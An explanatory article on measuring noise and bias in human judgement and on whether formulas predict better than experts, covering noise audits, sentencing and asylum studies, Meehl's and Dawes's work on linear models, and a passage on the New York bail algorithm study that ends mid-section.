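# Using algorithms to reduce noise and bias in human judgement, and why human scrutiny is still needed

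## What bias and noise are and how each is measured

Courts, hospitals, employers and government offices rely on people to make judgements about individual cases, such as how long a prison sentence should be, whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour, or which applicant should get a job. Two well-trained people often reach different answers from the same file, and this scatter is called noise. Whole groups of them can also lean the same way, for instance towards sentences that are too long, which is called bias. Algorithms can reduce both, because a fixed rule gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts, and its designers can test and correct it. But a rule can also be wrong in the same way every time, and it takes no account of anything that nobody has recorded. Partly for those reasons, and partly because of older ideas about what justice and accountability require, many lawyers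 and legislators want people to take part in such decisions and to review what an algorithm produces.

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Noise* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In the book, a judgement is a person's assessment of a matter on which reasonable experts may differ, but only within limits. For example, people don't expect two judges to give a robber exactly the same sentence, but most would be disturbed if one chose probation and the other fifteen years in prison.

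Error is the gap between a judgement and the right answer. Bias is the average error of a set of judgements, so it has a direction. Noise is unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same. Calling it unwanted assumes that the differences have no good reason behind them, which critics dispute. In a talk for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Sunstein illustrated the distinction with his bathroom scale, which always shows six pounds too many, so it is biased but not noisy. A noisy scale would read a little heavy one morning and a little light the next. In everyday speech, "bias" often means unequal treatment of racial or other social groups. This group bias is a separate problem, because a system can be right on average while being too harsh on one group and too lenient on another.

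An algorithm is any fixed procedure that turns recorded facts about a case into a score or a decision. It need not involve a computer. Sunstein gives the example of the Apgar score, for which doctors rate a newborn's appearance, pulse, reflexes, activity and breathing, then add up the points. More complex algorithms, such as machine-learning models, derive their own weights from thousands of past cases. Large language models fit the definition less well, since they can answer the same question differently at different times.

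### The error equation

Suppose that two judges each sentence the same two offenders, and that the right sentences happen to be known.

| | Case A | Case B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right sentence (years) | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Judge 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Judge 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Judge 1 is one year too lenient in case A and one year too harsh in case B. Judge 2 is three years too harsh in case A and one year too harsh in case B. The four errors are −1, +1, +3 and +1 years. The court's bias is their average, which is one year too harsh.

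Errors in opposite directions offset each other in an average, so statisticians usually square the errors before averaging them. The squares are 1, 1, 9 and 1, and their mean, the mean squared error, is 3.

The noise comes from comparing the judges with each other. In case A the average sentence is 4 years, and both judges are 2 years away from it, which gives a mean squared distance of 4. In case B they agree, which gives 0. The average over the two cases is 2, and that is the noise squared (the noise itself is the square root, about 1.4 years). The pieces fit together:

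mean squared error = bias² + noise²

3 = 1 + 2

Vasant Dhar, a data scientist who reviewed the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, compares this with Pythagoras's theorem, with bias and noise as the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle and total error as the longest. In this example, the average error is exactly one year in both cases. When the average error varies between cases, the bias has to be squared for each case and then averaged. Otherwise, undue harshness towards one kind of offender would cancel out undue leniency towards another.

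Noise can be divided into level noise and pattern noise. Level noise is the variation that arises because some judges are harsher on average than others. Over the two cases Judge 1 averages 4 years and Judge 2 averages 6, each a year away from the overall average of 5, so the square of level noise is 1. If severity were the only difference between them, Judge 1 would give 3 years in A and 5 in B, and Judge 2 would give 5 and 7. The judges actually differ by four years in A and agree in B, and each of the four sentences is one year away from the figure that severity alone would produce. This remaining variation is pattern noise, which arises because judges respond differently to the same kinds of case. Its square is also 1.

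noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

2 = 1 + 1

A judge's severity is a bias if one looks at that judge alone, but it is level noise in a court where other judges are more lenient. Pattern noise is harder to spot because judges who treat particular crimes differently might still have identical average sentences. Sunstein's example is a judge who is tough on car theft and easy on financial crime, alongside a colleague who does the opposite.

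Some of what looks like pattern noise is occasion noise, which is variation in one person's judgements of the same case at different times, influenced by mood, weather, fatigue or, on some evidence that Sunstein mentions, the result of a football match. In the example, occasion noise cannot be separated from the rest of the pattern noise because each judge sentenced each offender only once. Judge 2's six-year sentence in case A might reflect a settled view of that sort of crime or a passing mood. To find out, somebody would have to give the same judge the case again once the judge had forgotten it. Dhar tested himself in a similar way by grading each of his 120 student projects twice, assuming that he would not remember the first mark.

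If a rule replaced both judges, it could give 4 years in case A and 6 in case B, the averages of what the two judges gave. This rule would have no noise, its bias would still be one year, and its mean squared error would be 1, compared with 3 for the judges. A rule that gave 5 and 7 would also have no noise, but its bias would be two years and its mean squared error would be 4, which is worse than the judges' error. Applying a rule consistently removes the noise term from the equation, but the bias term still depends on how the rule was designed.

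Squaring the errors is a choice that treats an error of three years as nine times as bad as an error of one. It also treats a year too many as just as bad as a year too few, which a defendant or a victim may not accept. In this example, averaging the sizes of the errors and ignoring their signs gives the same ranking, with the first rule scoring 1, the judges 1.5 and the second rule 2.

### Why scattered errors do not cancel

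Noise does harm even when the errors average out. Dhar gives the example of two felons who both deserve five years in prison, but one gets three and the other gets seven. The average sentence is correct, but both sentences are wrong, and the shorter one does not compensate the man who serves two extra years.

Errors do cancel when several judgements of the same case go into a single decision. The first rule above removed the noise this way, by averaging two views of offender A and giving him the result. In ordinary practice one judge decides offender A's case, and no second judgement offsets that judge's error. Errors in separate insurance premiums don't cancel either. An insurer that sets one premium too low takes on a risk for less than it costs, and if it sets the next one too high it may lose the customer. Sunstein argues that such costs add up across the firm's business.

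Noise is also easier to measure than bias, because it can be calculated from several judgements of the same case without knowing the right answer. In the example, if the right sentences had been 1 year and 9 years instead of 3 and 5, the noise squared would still be 2, and only the bias and the total error would change. For a great many judgements nobody knows the right answer, and for a prison sentence it is not obvious what would count as knowing it. The bias of such judgements can be measured only against an agreed standard or a later outcome.

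### How a noise audit works

That is the basis of the noise audit, a study in which several people independently judge the same cases to measure how much their judgements vary. The cases are usually invented but realistic. The participants should be people whom the organisation treats as interchangeable, so that any of them might have been given the case in ordinary work. They answer anonymously and without conferring, since people in a group discussion tend to move towards the first opinion they hear. Before the results come in, the organisers ask managers how much disagreement they expect. The organisers then calculate the spread of judgements for each case and average it over the cases. If each person judges enough cases, the organisers can also separate level noise from pattern noise, and by repeating some cases they can estimate occasion noise.

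The book grew out of an audit that Kahneman ran at an insurance company and described in a 2022 interview in Issues in Science and Technology, *Try to design an approach to making a judgment*. He gave the same cases to a large number of underwriters, the employees who set the price of a policy, and had each one set a premium. He also asked executives how far apart they expected two underwriters to be, and the most common answer was 10%. The actual difference was closer to 50%. The book reports 55%, based on five invented customers, and calculates it as the difference between two underwriters' premiums divided by their average. If the average premium is $10,000, a 10% difference means quotes of $9,500 and $10,500, while a 55% difference means quotes of $7,250 and $12,750.

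The audit covered one company and could not determine whether its premiums were too high or too low overall. Kahneman was struck by the size of the noise and equally by the fact that nobody there had been aware of it. He attributes their unawareness to a lack of feedback. Underwriters never learn whether a premium was right, so they grow confident by agreeing with themselves. When a new case resembles an old one, the same answer comes to mind, and that feels like confirmation. The process never shows them the different answer a colleague would have given.

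### The 1981 study of federal judges

The best-known noise audit of sentencing long predates the term. For *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), professional interviewers interviewed 264 active US federal district judges in their chambers in autumn 1979. Each judge sentenced the same sixteen imaginary offenders, eight bank robbers and eight fraudsters. A card gave seven facts about each offender: crime, age, criminal record, role, guilty plea or trial, the money involved, and either weapon use or membership of a criminal organisation. Each fact had one of two widely separated values, such as no arrests or twelve, and the researchers balanced the combinations to isolate each fact's effect. The judges could combine prison, supervision and a fine as they liked.

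The 208 judges in the analysis gave an average prison term of 84 months. The facts of the case accounted for 45% of the variation in prison terms. Differences between judges in overall severity accounted for 21%, which is level noise squared as a share of the total. The remaining 34% came from interactions, mostly between particular judges and particular facts, so it was mostly pattern noise. The largest interaction, at 11.7% of the total, came from judges' disagreement about how much worse bank robbery is than fraud, or whether it is worse at all. If we count only the differences in overall severity and the interactions that Clancy and colleagues could tie to a judge and a single fact (22.8%), the identity of the judge explains about 44% of the variation, nearly as much as the facts of the case.

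Supervision and fines were noisier still. The facts of the case accounted for 1% of the variation in the length of supervision and 4% of the variation in fines, while the judges' general tendencies accounted for 55% and 38%. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein point out that all the judges agreed on imprisonment in only three of the sixteen cases, and that in a case where the average term was 1.1 years, one judge chose 15 years.

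The judges differed partly because they had different aims. Each judge named the main purpose of the sentence for four of the sixteen cases, and a majority named the same purpose in only three of the sixteen. Judges who aimed to keep the offender off the streets tended to give longer terms than judges who aimed at rehabilitation. Among the 116 judges who had answered all the relevant questions, attitudes to punishment, political outlook and region together explained about 40% of the differences in average prison time. Southern judges were harsher, and self-described liberals were more lenient. Some of the disagreement arose because judges differed widely over how severe a given combination of prison, supervision and fine was. Sunstein calls this scaling noise. Two people can agree on how kind a friend is, for example, and still rate that kindness 3 and 4 out of 5.

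Clancy and colleagues caution that the percentages indicate disagreement but do not precisely measure disparity in real sentences. Each card gave the judges seven facts, fewer than they would have in court. More information might have brought the judges closer together, although earlier research suggested that sentencers rely on about five factors anyway. The percentages also depend on the study's use of extreme values. If the sixteen offenders had been more alike, differences between cases would have explained less of the variation in sentences, and differences between judges would have explained a larger share. Each judge saw each case only once, so the study could not isolate occasion noise.

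### Noise in real decisions

Real cases avoid the artificiality, but no two judges sentence the same defendant. Researchers therefore compare judges who draw their cases from the same pool. If cases are assigned at random, then over hundreds of cases each judge's caseload should be about equally serious, and lasting differences in outcome come from the judges.

*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, by Anderson, Kling and Stith, used this kind of comparison to estimate that in 1986–87, just before federal sentencing guidelines took effect, the average sentences of two typical federal judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. Comparing averages captures only level noise, so total noise could have been much larger than this figure, which is small beside the 1981 results. Suppose Judge 2 in the example had given 6 years in case A and 2 in case B, the reverse of Judge 1. The two judges'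 averages would be the same, so the comparison would detect no noise, even though they differed by four years on each offender.

In asylum cases, even officials' average grant rates differ widely. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed records from the US asylum system, where a clerk randomly assigns each application to an official. The records covered 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges over four and a half years, and 133,000 decisions over seven years by 884 asylum officers, who make the first decision on many claims. To keep the comparison fair, they compared decisions on applicants of the same nationality within the same office or court. Colombians in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Half the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians that were more than 50% above or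 below the court's average. In one regional office, asylum officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0% to 68%.

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues do not expect perfect agreement. They accept that officials' assessments of whether an applicant's story is true will vary more than their readings of the law. Chance also makes some batches of applications differ from others, but it could hardly produce differences this large among adjudicators who each handled many applications.

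The Miami figures also show a minimum level of error, even though nobody knows which applicants deserved asylum. This assumes that each application had a right answer and that the two judges' caseloads were alike. If half the applicants deserved asylum, the first judge wrongly refused at least 45 in every hundred and the second wrongly granted at least 38. A different share would change how the errors divide between the judges, but the two error rates would still add up to at least 83 percentage points. At least one judge was therefore wrong in more than four cases out of ten.

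Level noise is the easiest kind of noise to see in grant rates. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein think it makes up most of the noise in asylum decisions, but they tentatively expect pattern noise to be the larger part in most other fields.

### Judges who each follow a different rule

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that magistrates' bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, were noisy but more orderly than random choices. The study used records from 2020 to 2025, covering 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates. After a short hearing, the magistrate either grants a personal bond, which lets the defendant go home on a promise to return, or sets a secured bond, which requires payment before release. The magistrates granted a personal bond in 17.5% of cases.

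The researchers tried to imitate each magistrate with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age, past warrants and pending charges that ends in "grant" or "refuse". Many trees can fit the same decisions about equally well, so the researchers first generated all the trees that fit each magistrate's decisions well. In about 18% of the cases, none of the magistrate's well-fitting trees matched the actual decision. The researchers set those cases aside and fitted a new tree for each magistrate, at most five questions deep, to the rest. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new tree reproduced at least 85% of the remaining decisions.

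That figure overstates the trees' accuracy, since removing the cases that every good model gets wrong is bound to improve the next model's score. Before the removal, the best simple trees matched between about 60% and 99% of a magistrate's decisions, and they reached 85% for only four of the 21 magistrates. Still, a few recorded facts are enough to predict a large share of most of these magistrates' decisions.

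The trees differed between magistrates. Age mattered for all 21 magistrates and the number of past warrants for 19, but the weights varied, and other facts, including race, mattered only for some. A tree that fitted one magistrate usually did badly on a colleague's cases. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the trees for Judge 4 and Judge 9 gave opposite results 94% of the time. Manchanda and colleagues then compared actual decisions in similar cases. By their summary figure, two similar cases before the same magistrate ended the same way 76% of the time, with most individual magistrates between 60% and 80%. When the two cases went to different magistrates, they ended the same way about 55% of the time.

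They describe 55% as close to random guessing. That is true if each magistrate tosses a coin, but the level of chance agreement depends on the mix of outcomes. Two magistrates who ignored the facts and each refused 82.5% of defendants at random, the overall rate here, would agree about 71% of the time. The drop from 76% to 55% is more informative. It suggests that much of the noise in this court is stable, meaning that magistrates apply different rules and a defendant's prospects depend on whose rule applies. That part of the noise would remain even if each magistrate followed his or her own rule perfectly.

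Not all of the variation in these records is noise. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of the cases that every tree had got wrong, and found an explanation for each one. Some forms contained mistakes. In other cases the magistrate knew about charges in another county, or had heard details at the hearing that the database doesn't record. For example, two family assaults fell in the same legal category, but in the first a man had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and in the second a man had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child. The magistrate released the first man on a personal bond and refused one to the second. A rule that used only the court records would have had no basis for treating the two men differently. A noise audit avoids this problem by giving everyone the same file, but its cases are invented.

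## Why a consistent formula often predicts better than an expert

The Houston magistrates sometimes knew things that no database recorded, so one might expect experts like them to predict better than a formula. The American psychologist Paul Meehl examined that expectation in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a person combines the facts of a case in their head. The term comes from clinical psychology, but an admissions tutor or a parole board works the same way. In statistical, or mechanical, prediction, a formula combines the facts. The comparison concerns only this step, so people may have gathered the facts for both methods, and some of the facts may be people's own ratings, such as an interviewer's score for motivation.

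In the roughly twenty studies Meehl had, the formula generally did at least as well as the clinician. By 1965 he knew of only one study in which clinicians had done better, and Dawes recounts in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg soon disputed it. By 1996 there were 136 studies, and Grove and Meehl found in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the formula almost always equalled or beat the person.

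*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, published in 2000 by Grove, Zald and colleagues, is the best-known meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) on this question. It compared clinicians' predictions about human health and behaviour with those made by formulas. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Neither method had a clear lead in the rest. Clinicians often match a formula but seldom beat it, and a formula is usually much cheaper to apply.

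### A formula that copies the expert

Statisticians usually build a prediction formula from the recorded outcomes of past cases. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, asked whether a formula could improve on an expert without using any outcomes. He took an expert's past judgements and found the weighted sum of the recorded facts about each case that best reproduced those judgements. This sum, called a linear model of the judge, then replaces the expert on new cases.

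Goldberg tested the idea on data that Meehl had collected from seven American hospitals and clinics on 861 psychiatric patients whose diagnosis was clearly either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only each patient's scores on eleven scales of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, and rated how psychotic the patient seemed. Meehl had picked this task because clinicians believed that the pattern among the scores mattered more than each score alone, which, if true, meant that a weighted sum should do badly.

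The measure of accuracy was the correlation between the ratings and the diagnoses, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. Adding two points to every rating does not change the correlation, so this measure ignores a constant bias and reflects how well someone tells cases apart.

The model was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated in 86% of the comparisons. The average gain was small, from 0.28 to 0.31, but the models' advantage held on cases that were not used to build them. Models built on a tenth of the cases were more accurate than their psychologists 72% of the time on the other nine-tenths.

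Goldberg explained that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, tiredness and distraction make the ratings fluctuate, and this occasion noise can only reduce accuracy. The model removes the noise but keeps the clinician's usual way of weighing the scores, including the clinician's consistent mistakes.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better still, with a correlation of 0.35. A model of one psychologist keeps that psychologist's peculiarities, which averaging largely cancels out. Modelling the average did not improve accuracy further. But averaging requires 29 people to read every file, while a model requires one psychologist's ratings only when it is built.

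### The lens model equation

An equation that the psychologist Ledyard Tucker published in 1964 separates the reasons why a judgement succeeds or fails. It belongs to the "lens model" of Egon Brunswik, in which a person sees an outcome only indirectly, through facts called cues, much as one sees an object through a lens. The statistician fits two weighted sums to the same cues. One predicts the outcome as well as possible, and the other predicts the judge's judgements. The judge's accuracy is then:

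rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Every term is a correlation:

- **rₐ, achievement**, is the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes.
- **Rₑ, environmental predictability**, is the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues. It is the most that any weighted sum could achieve.
- **Rₛ, consistency**, is the correlation between the judgements and the weighted sum that best imitates them.
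- **G, matching**, is the correlation between the predictions of the two weighted sums. It is high when the judge weighs the cues in a way that suits the outcome.
- **C, unmodelled knowledge**, is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge's departures from his or her own formula tend to be right, perhaps because of a useful pattern among the cues or a fact missing from the file.

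Suppose a parole officer has no useful knowledge beyond a weighted sum, so C and the second half of the equation are both 0. If predictability is 0.7, matching is 0.8 and consistency is 0.75, the officer's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.42. A model of the officer applies the same weights every time, so its consistency is 1 and its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The model uses no information that the officer lacks, so the whole gain of 0.14 comes from removing inconsistency. A formula fitted to actual outcomes would reach 0.70, because it would also correct the officer's weights.

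To match the model, the officer would need enough extra knowledge for C to be about 0.30, since the two square roots multiply to about 0.47 and the gap to make up is 0.14. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a working paper that pools almost 320,000 judgements from 78 works, reports an average C of only 0.05. Across its 259 settings, judges' accuracy averaged 0.55 and the estimated accuracy of their models averaged 0.64.

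The low figure for C depends partly on an assumption. Many of the experimental papers gave no value for it, so Karelaia and Hogarth assumed zero, which they thought reasonable for experiments with made-up data. C was higher, at 0.13, where judges had to find or assess the cues for themselves, and Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that these judges were using information that the researchers' models had left out. In the parole example, a C of 0.13 would raise the officer's accuracy to about 0.48, short of the model's 0.56. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* adds that earlier reviews did not correct for measurement error and other faults in the original studies, so the averages are approximate.

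The name "consistency" can also mislead, because a judge who applied a complicated rule perfectly every time would still have an Rₛ below 1 if a weighted sum could not fully reproduce the rule. The model discards these regular departures from the weighted sum along with the random ones. It predicts better than the judge only when removing the noise improves accuracy more than losing the judge's knowledge reduces it.

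### Why the exact weights matter so little

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, tested whether a model of an expert does well because of how the expert weighs the facts. He replaced the expert's weights with arbitrary ones. He called a weighted sum "proper" if a statistician had chosen the weights to predict the outcome as well as possible, and "improper" otherwise. Goldberg's models are improper, as are formulas that give every fact the same weight or use weights a computer picks at random.

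Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan compared these formulas in five studies. They put the facts on a common scale and fixed the direction of each in advance, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. For the random formulas, they drew 10,000 sets of weights per study. The correlations with the outcomes were as follows:

| What was predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
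|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The figures in the first three columns, including those for random weights, are averages. Random weights matched or beat the judges in every study, and in three of the five they also beat the models of the judges. Equal weights beat the models of the judges in all five. These results weaken part of Goldberg's reasoning. Consistency helps a model of a judge, but the judge's particular weights seem to add little once it is known whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction.

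A consistent formula often predicts well partly because different weighted sums of the same facts tend to give similar results. Suppose two facts, X and Y, are uncorrelated and measured on the same scale. One formula counts X twice and Y once, and another counts Y twice and X once. Each gives more weight to a different fact, yet their results have a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y are correlated at 0.5, as test scores and school grades might be, the correlation between the results rises to 0.93. A formula can therefore have weights far from the best ones and still lose little accuracy.

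Fitted weights also contain error, because a statistician estimates them from a sample, and in a small sample they partly reflect chance patterns that will not recur. Dawes says that with fewer than 15 or 20 past cases for each fact in the formula, equal weights are likely to do better on new cases. *Getting more wisdom from the crowd* cites a proof that equal weights vary less than fitted ones. Random weights are noisy too, but averaging a great many sets of them gives equal weights. The averaged formula predicts better than the typical random one for much the same reason that 29 psychologists together did better than one.

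An expert still has to decide which facts belong in the formula and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes says the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add", and thinks people are good at the first task and bad at the second. In a study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the same doctors had recorded did.

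Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of modelling judges. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios. The officers were right about 74% of the firms on average, and their models about 72%. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, some of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72% of the models beat their loan officers, so the result depended on how the ratios entered the formula. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

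### Random weights against professional assessors

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, extended the random-weight test using records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Supervisors later rated the candidates' performance at work.

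Yu and Kuncel had a computer combine the seven ratings in two random ways. One method drew a set of positive weights and applied it to every candidate, while the other drew new weights for each candidate. Neither method used information about which qualities matter most, and the two differed only in consistency. Yu and Kuncel ran each method 10,000 times and averaged the correlations with job performance.

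| Method | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same random weights for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Random weighting was half as accurate when the weights changed from one candidate to the next. The consistent random formula beat the assessors in 77% of the runs at Company A and in every run for both samples from Company B. At Company B, the assessors did about as well as random weights that changed with every candidate. They may even have had more information than the formulas, such as CVs and impressions from meeting the candidates.

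The figures for the best-fitting weights are somewhat inflated, because Yu and Kuncel fitted and tested them on the same people. They also had too few candidates per assessor to evaluate each one individually, so the average may hide a few good assessors. The assessors supplied all seven ratings that the formulas used.

All the correlations in the table are low. Dawes pointed out that a formula's predictions had a correlation of about 0.4 with later faculty ratings, while an admissions committee's had a correlation of about 0.2. A dean replied, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that the formula accounted for 16% of the variation in the ratings and the committee for 4%, and that nobody had shown that the rest could be predicted. He was right that the formula predicted better, but an institution that uses it will still be wrong about many people.

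### Poorly chosen outcomes and changed conditions

A formula's accuracy is measured against the outcome that someone chose to record. Yu and Kuncel used supervisors' ratings, which are themselves judgements. If supervisors undervalued quiet employees, a formula fitted to their ratings would mark down quiet applicants every time, and this would raise its measured accuracy.

Dawes concedes that most studies predict short-term outcomes such as grades. A graduate school might prefer to know how its students' careers will turn out, but that would take at least twenty years to learn, and nobody has defined career success well. Some critics think experts would predict such outcomes better, and Dawes replies that these critics have had 25 years to produce an example. His reply answers the critics, but it doesn't help an institution that has picked the wrong outcome to predict, because the institution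 can't detect that mistake from the formula's accuracy score.

When the outcome cannot be measured, Dawes recommends giving equal weights to the considerations that people agree are relevant. His example is a 1974 dispute in Denver over new police ammunition. The policymakers cared about whether a bullet would stop an attacker, how likely it was to cause serious injury, and how likely it was to harm bystanders. They couldn't agree on the weights, so the researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman proposed equal ones and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on all three. The bullet with the highest score stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure, and the city adopted it.

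In practice, the equal weights favoured avoiding injury. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so counting them separately gave avoiding injury roughly two-thirds of the weight. That may have been a good policy, but no statistical result could justify it. A points system for sentencing would raise the same difficulty, because its weights would reflect views about what punishment is for.

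A formula's accuracy can also vary from one group of cases to another. Goldberg reports that a fixed formula, which adds three MMPI scores and subtracts two, had a correlation of 0.44 with the diagnoses over all 861 patients, but this ranged from 0.27 to 0.56 in the seven separate samples. In one sample the typical psychologist, at 0.43, did better than the formula, at 0.39. An organisation therefore cannot assume that a formula borrowed from elsewhere will work equally well on its own cases, or that a formula in use for years will still work as well if the population has changed.

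A formula's tolerance for wrong weights doesn't help if a fact that used to predict a higher outcome starts to predict a lower one. For example, if X and Y are unrelated facts on the same scale and the outcome changes from X + Y to X − Y, the old formula's predictions will have zero correlation with the new outcomes. The formula would keep adding Y until somebody compared its predictions with recent outcomes. Experts might notice the change sooner, but only if they learn how their cases end, which the insurance underwriters in Kahneman's audit never did.

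### The broken leg

Meehl himself described the best-known reason for departing from a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are so rare. Psychologists now call any rare, decisive fact outside the formula a "broken leg".

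Most studies of clinical and statistical prediction gave the person and the formula the same information, so they provide little evidence about cases where the person knows more. Since experts such as the Houston magistrates sometimes know things that are not in the file, it seems sensible to use the formula and let an expert make exceptions.

But the expert also makes exceptions in ordinary cases. Suppose a formula answers yes or no and is right in 70% of ordinary cases. A thousand cases include ten broken legs, all of which the formula gets wrong and the expert corrects. The expert also reverses the formula's answer in fifty ordinary cases, mistakenly believing they are special. The formula was right about 35 of these and wrong about 15, so reversing it loses twenty correct answers. Overall, the expert gets ten fewer answers right than the formula would have alone, despite spotting every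 broken leg. With 25 mistaken exceptions instead of fifty, the gains and losses would cancel. For yes-or-no answers, exceptions help only if more than half of them are right.

Yu and Kuncel think that experts usually do more harm than good when they override a formula, because broken legs (decisive facts that the formula leaves out) are rare by definition, while chances to make an error are common. A warning sign also tends to come with a compelling story, which draws attention away from duller but more relevant facts. Field studies in which officials can reject an algorithm's advice test this argument more directly.

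Experts may not discover that they make too many exceptions. Dawes points out that people remember the striking case in which someone defied the formula and forget the failures. Making an exception can also help produce the success that seems to justify it. An admissions officer who takes a student with low scores may feel vindicated when the student does well, although much of that success is due to the teaching. The formula's mistakes, by contrast, are easy to see. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's diagnostic formula because it made "obvious errors", even though neither Dawes nor Goldberg knew of anyone who had found a clinician who did better at the task.

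Exceptions can also be unfair to people who never get one. If a university with a fixed number of places admits a low-scoring applicant because of a special talent, it turns away someone with a higher score. Dawes observes that this person might have had an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. Who gets an exception then depends partly on which reader opened the file, which brings back the noise that the formula had removed.

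An organisation can use an expert's knowledge and still keep most of the formula's consistency. Yu and Kuncel suggest, as one option, having the expert rate the case and entering that rating into the formula as one more fact with a fixed weight. An unusual impression can then shift the result only by a limited amount. For true broken legs, the organisation could allow exceptions only for decisive facts that a second person can check, and require the expert to write down the reason before the outcome is known. Dawes recommends that clinicians keep this kind of record of their own predictions, so that they remember their failures as well as their successes. If one kind of exception keeps proving right, the organisation can add the fact behind it to the formula.

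## Judges, doctors and recruiters compared with algorithms

Every patient in Goldberg's study already had a diagnosis, so he could check the psychologists and the formulas on the same 861 people. Courts are harder to study because when a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to compare judges with an algorithm despite this problem.

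### The New York bail study

Judges in New York City, like the Houston magistrates, decide whether a defendant can go home before trial on a promise to return or must pay bail first. Defendants who can't afford bail stay in jail. The decision was supposed to depend on a prediction of whether the defendant would fail to appear in court, and a formula can make the same prediction. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues compare this kind of decision to choosing whether to carry an umbrella, which requires a forecast of rain but not an understanding of what causes it.

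The study used records of arrests in the city from November 2008 to November 2013, which include about 758,000 release decisions. The algorithm consisted of gradient-boosted decision trees. The computer first builds a short tree that makes a rough prediction, then a second tree that predicts the errors of the first, and so on, and adds up the results to get one risk score. The trees used only facts the judge also had at the hearing, such as the current charge and the defendant's criminal record.

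Researchers could train the algorithm only on released defendants, because only they had the chance to miss a court date. This is the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. Jailed defendants might not have behaved like released ones with the same record, because a judge may have jailed someone for something that isn't in the record, such as a threat made during the hearing.

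Kleinberg and colleagues got round much of this problem by using the level noise among the judges. The court assigned cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 15 of the 90 miss a court date. Strict judges release 80 of every 100, and 13 of the 80 miss one. The researchers can take the 90 whom the lenient judges released and count the ten with the highest risk scores as jailed. If six of those ten are among the 15 who missed court, 80 people remain free and nine of them miss a court date. Using the algorithm's scores this way jails as many people as the strict judges do, with four fewer missed appearances, and every outcome in the comparison comes from the records.

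This method cannot cover defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the researchers tried several assumptions about them to allow for different amounts of unrecorded information behind the judges' decisions.

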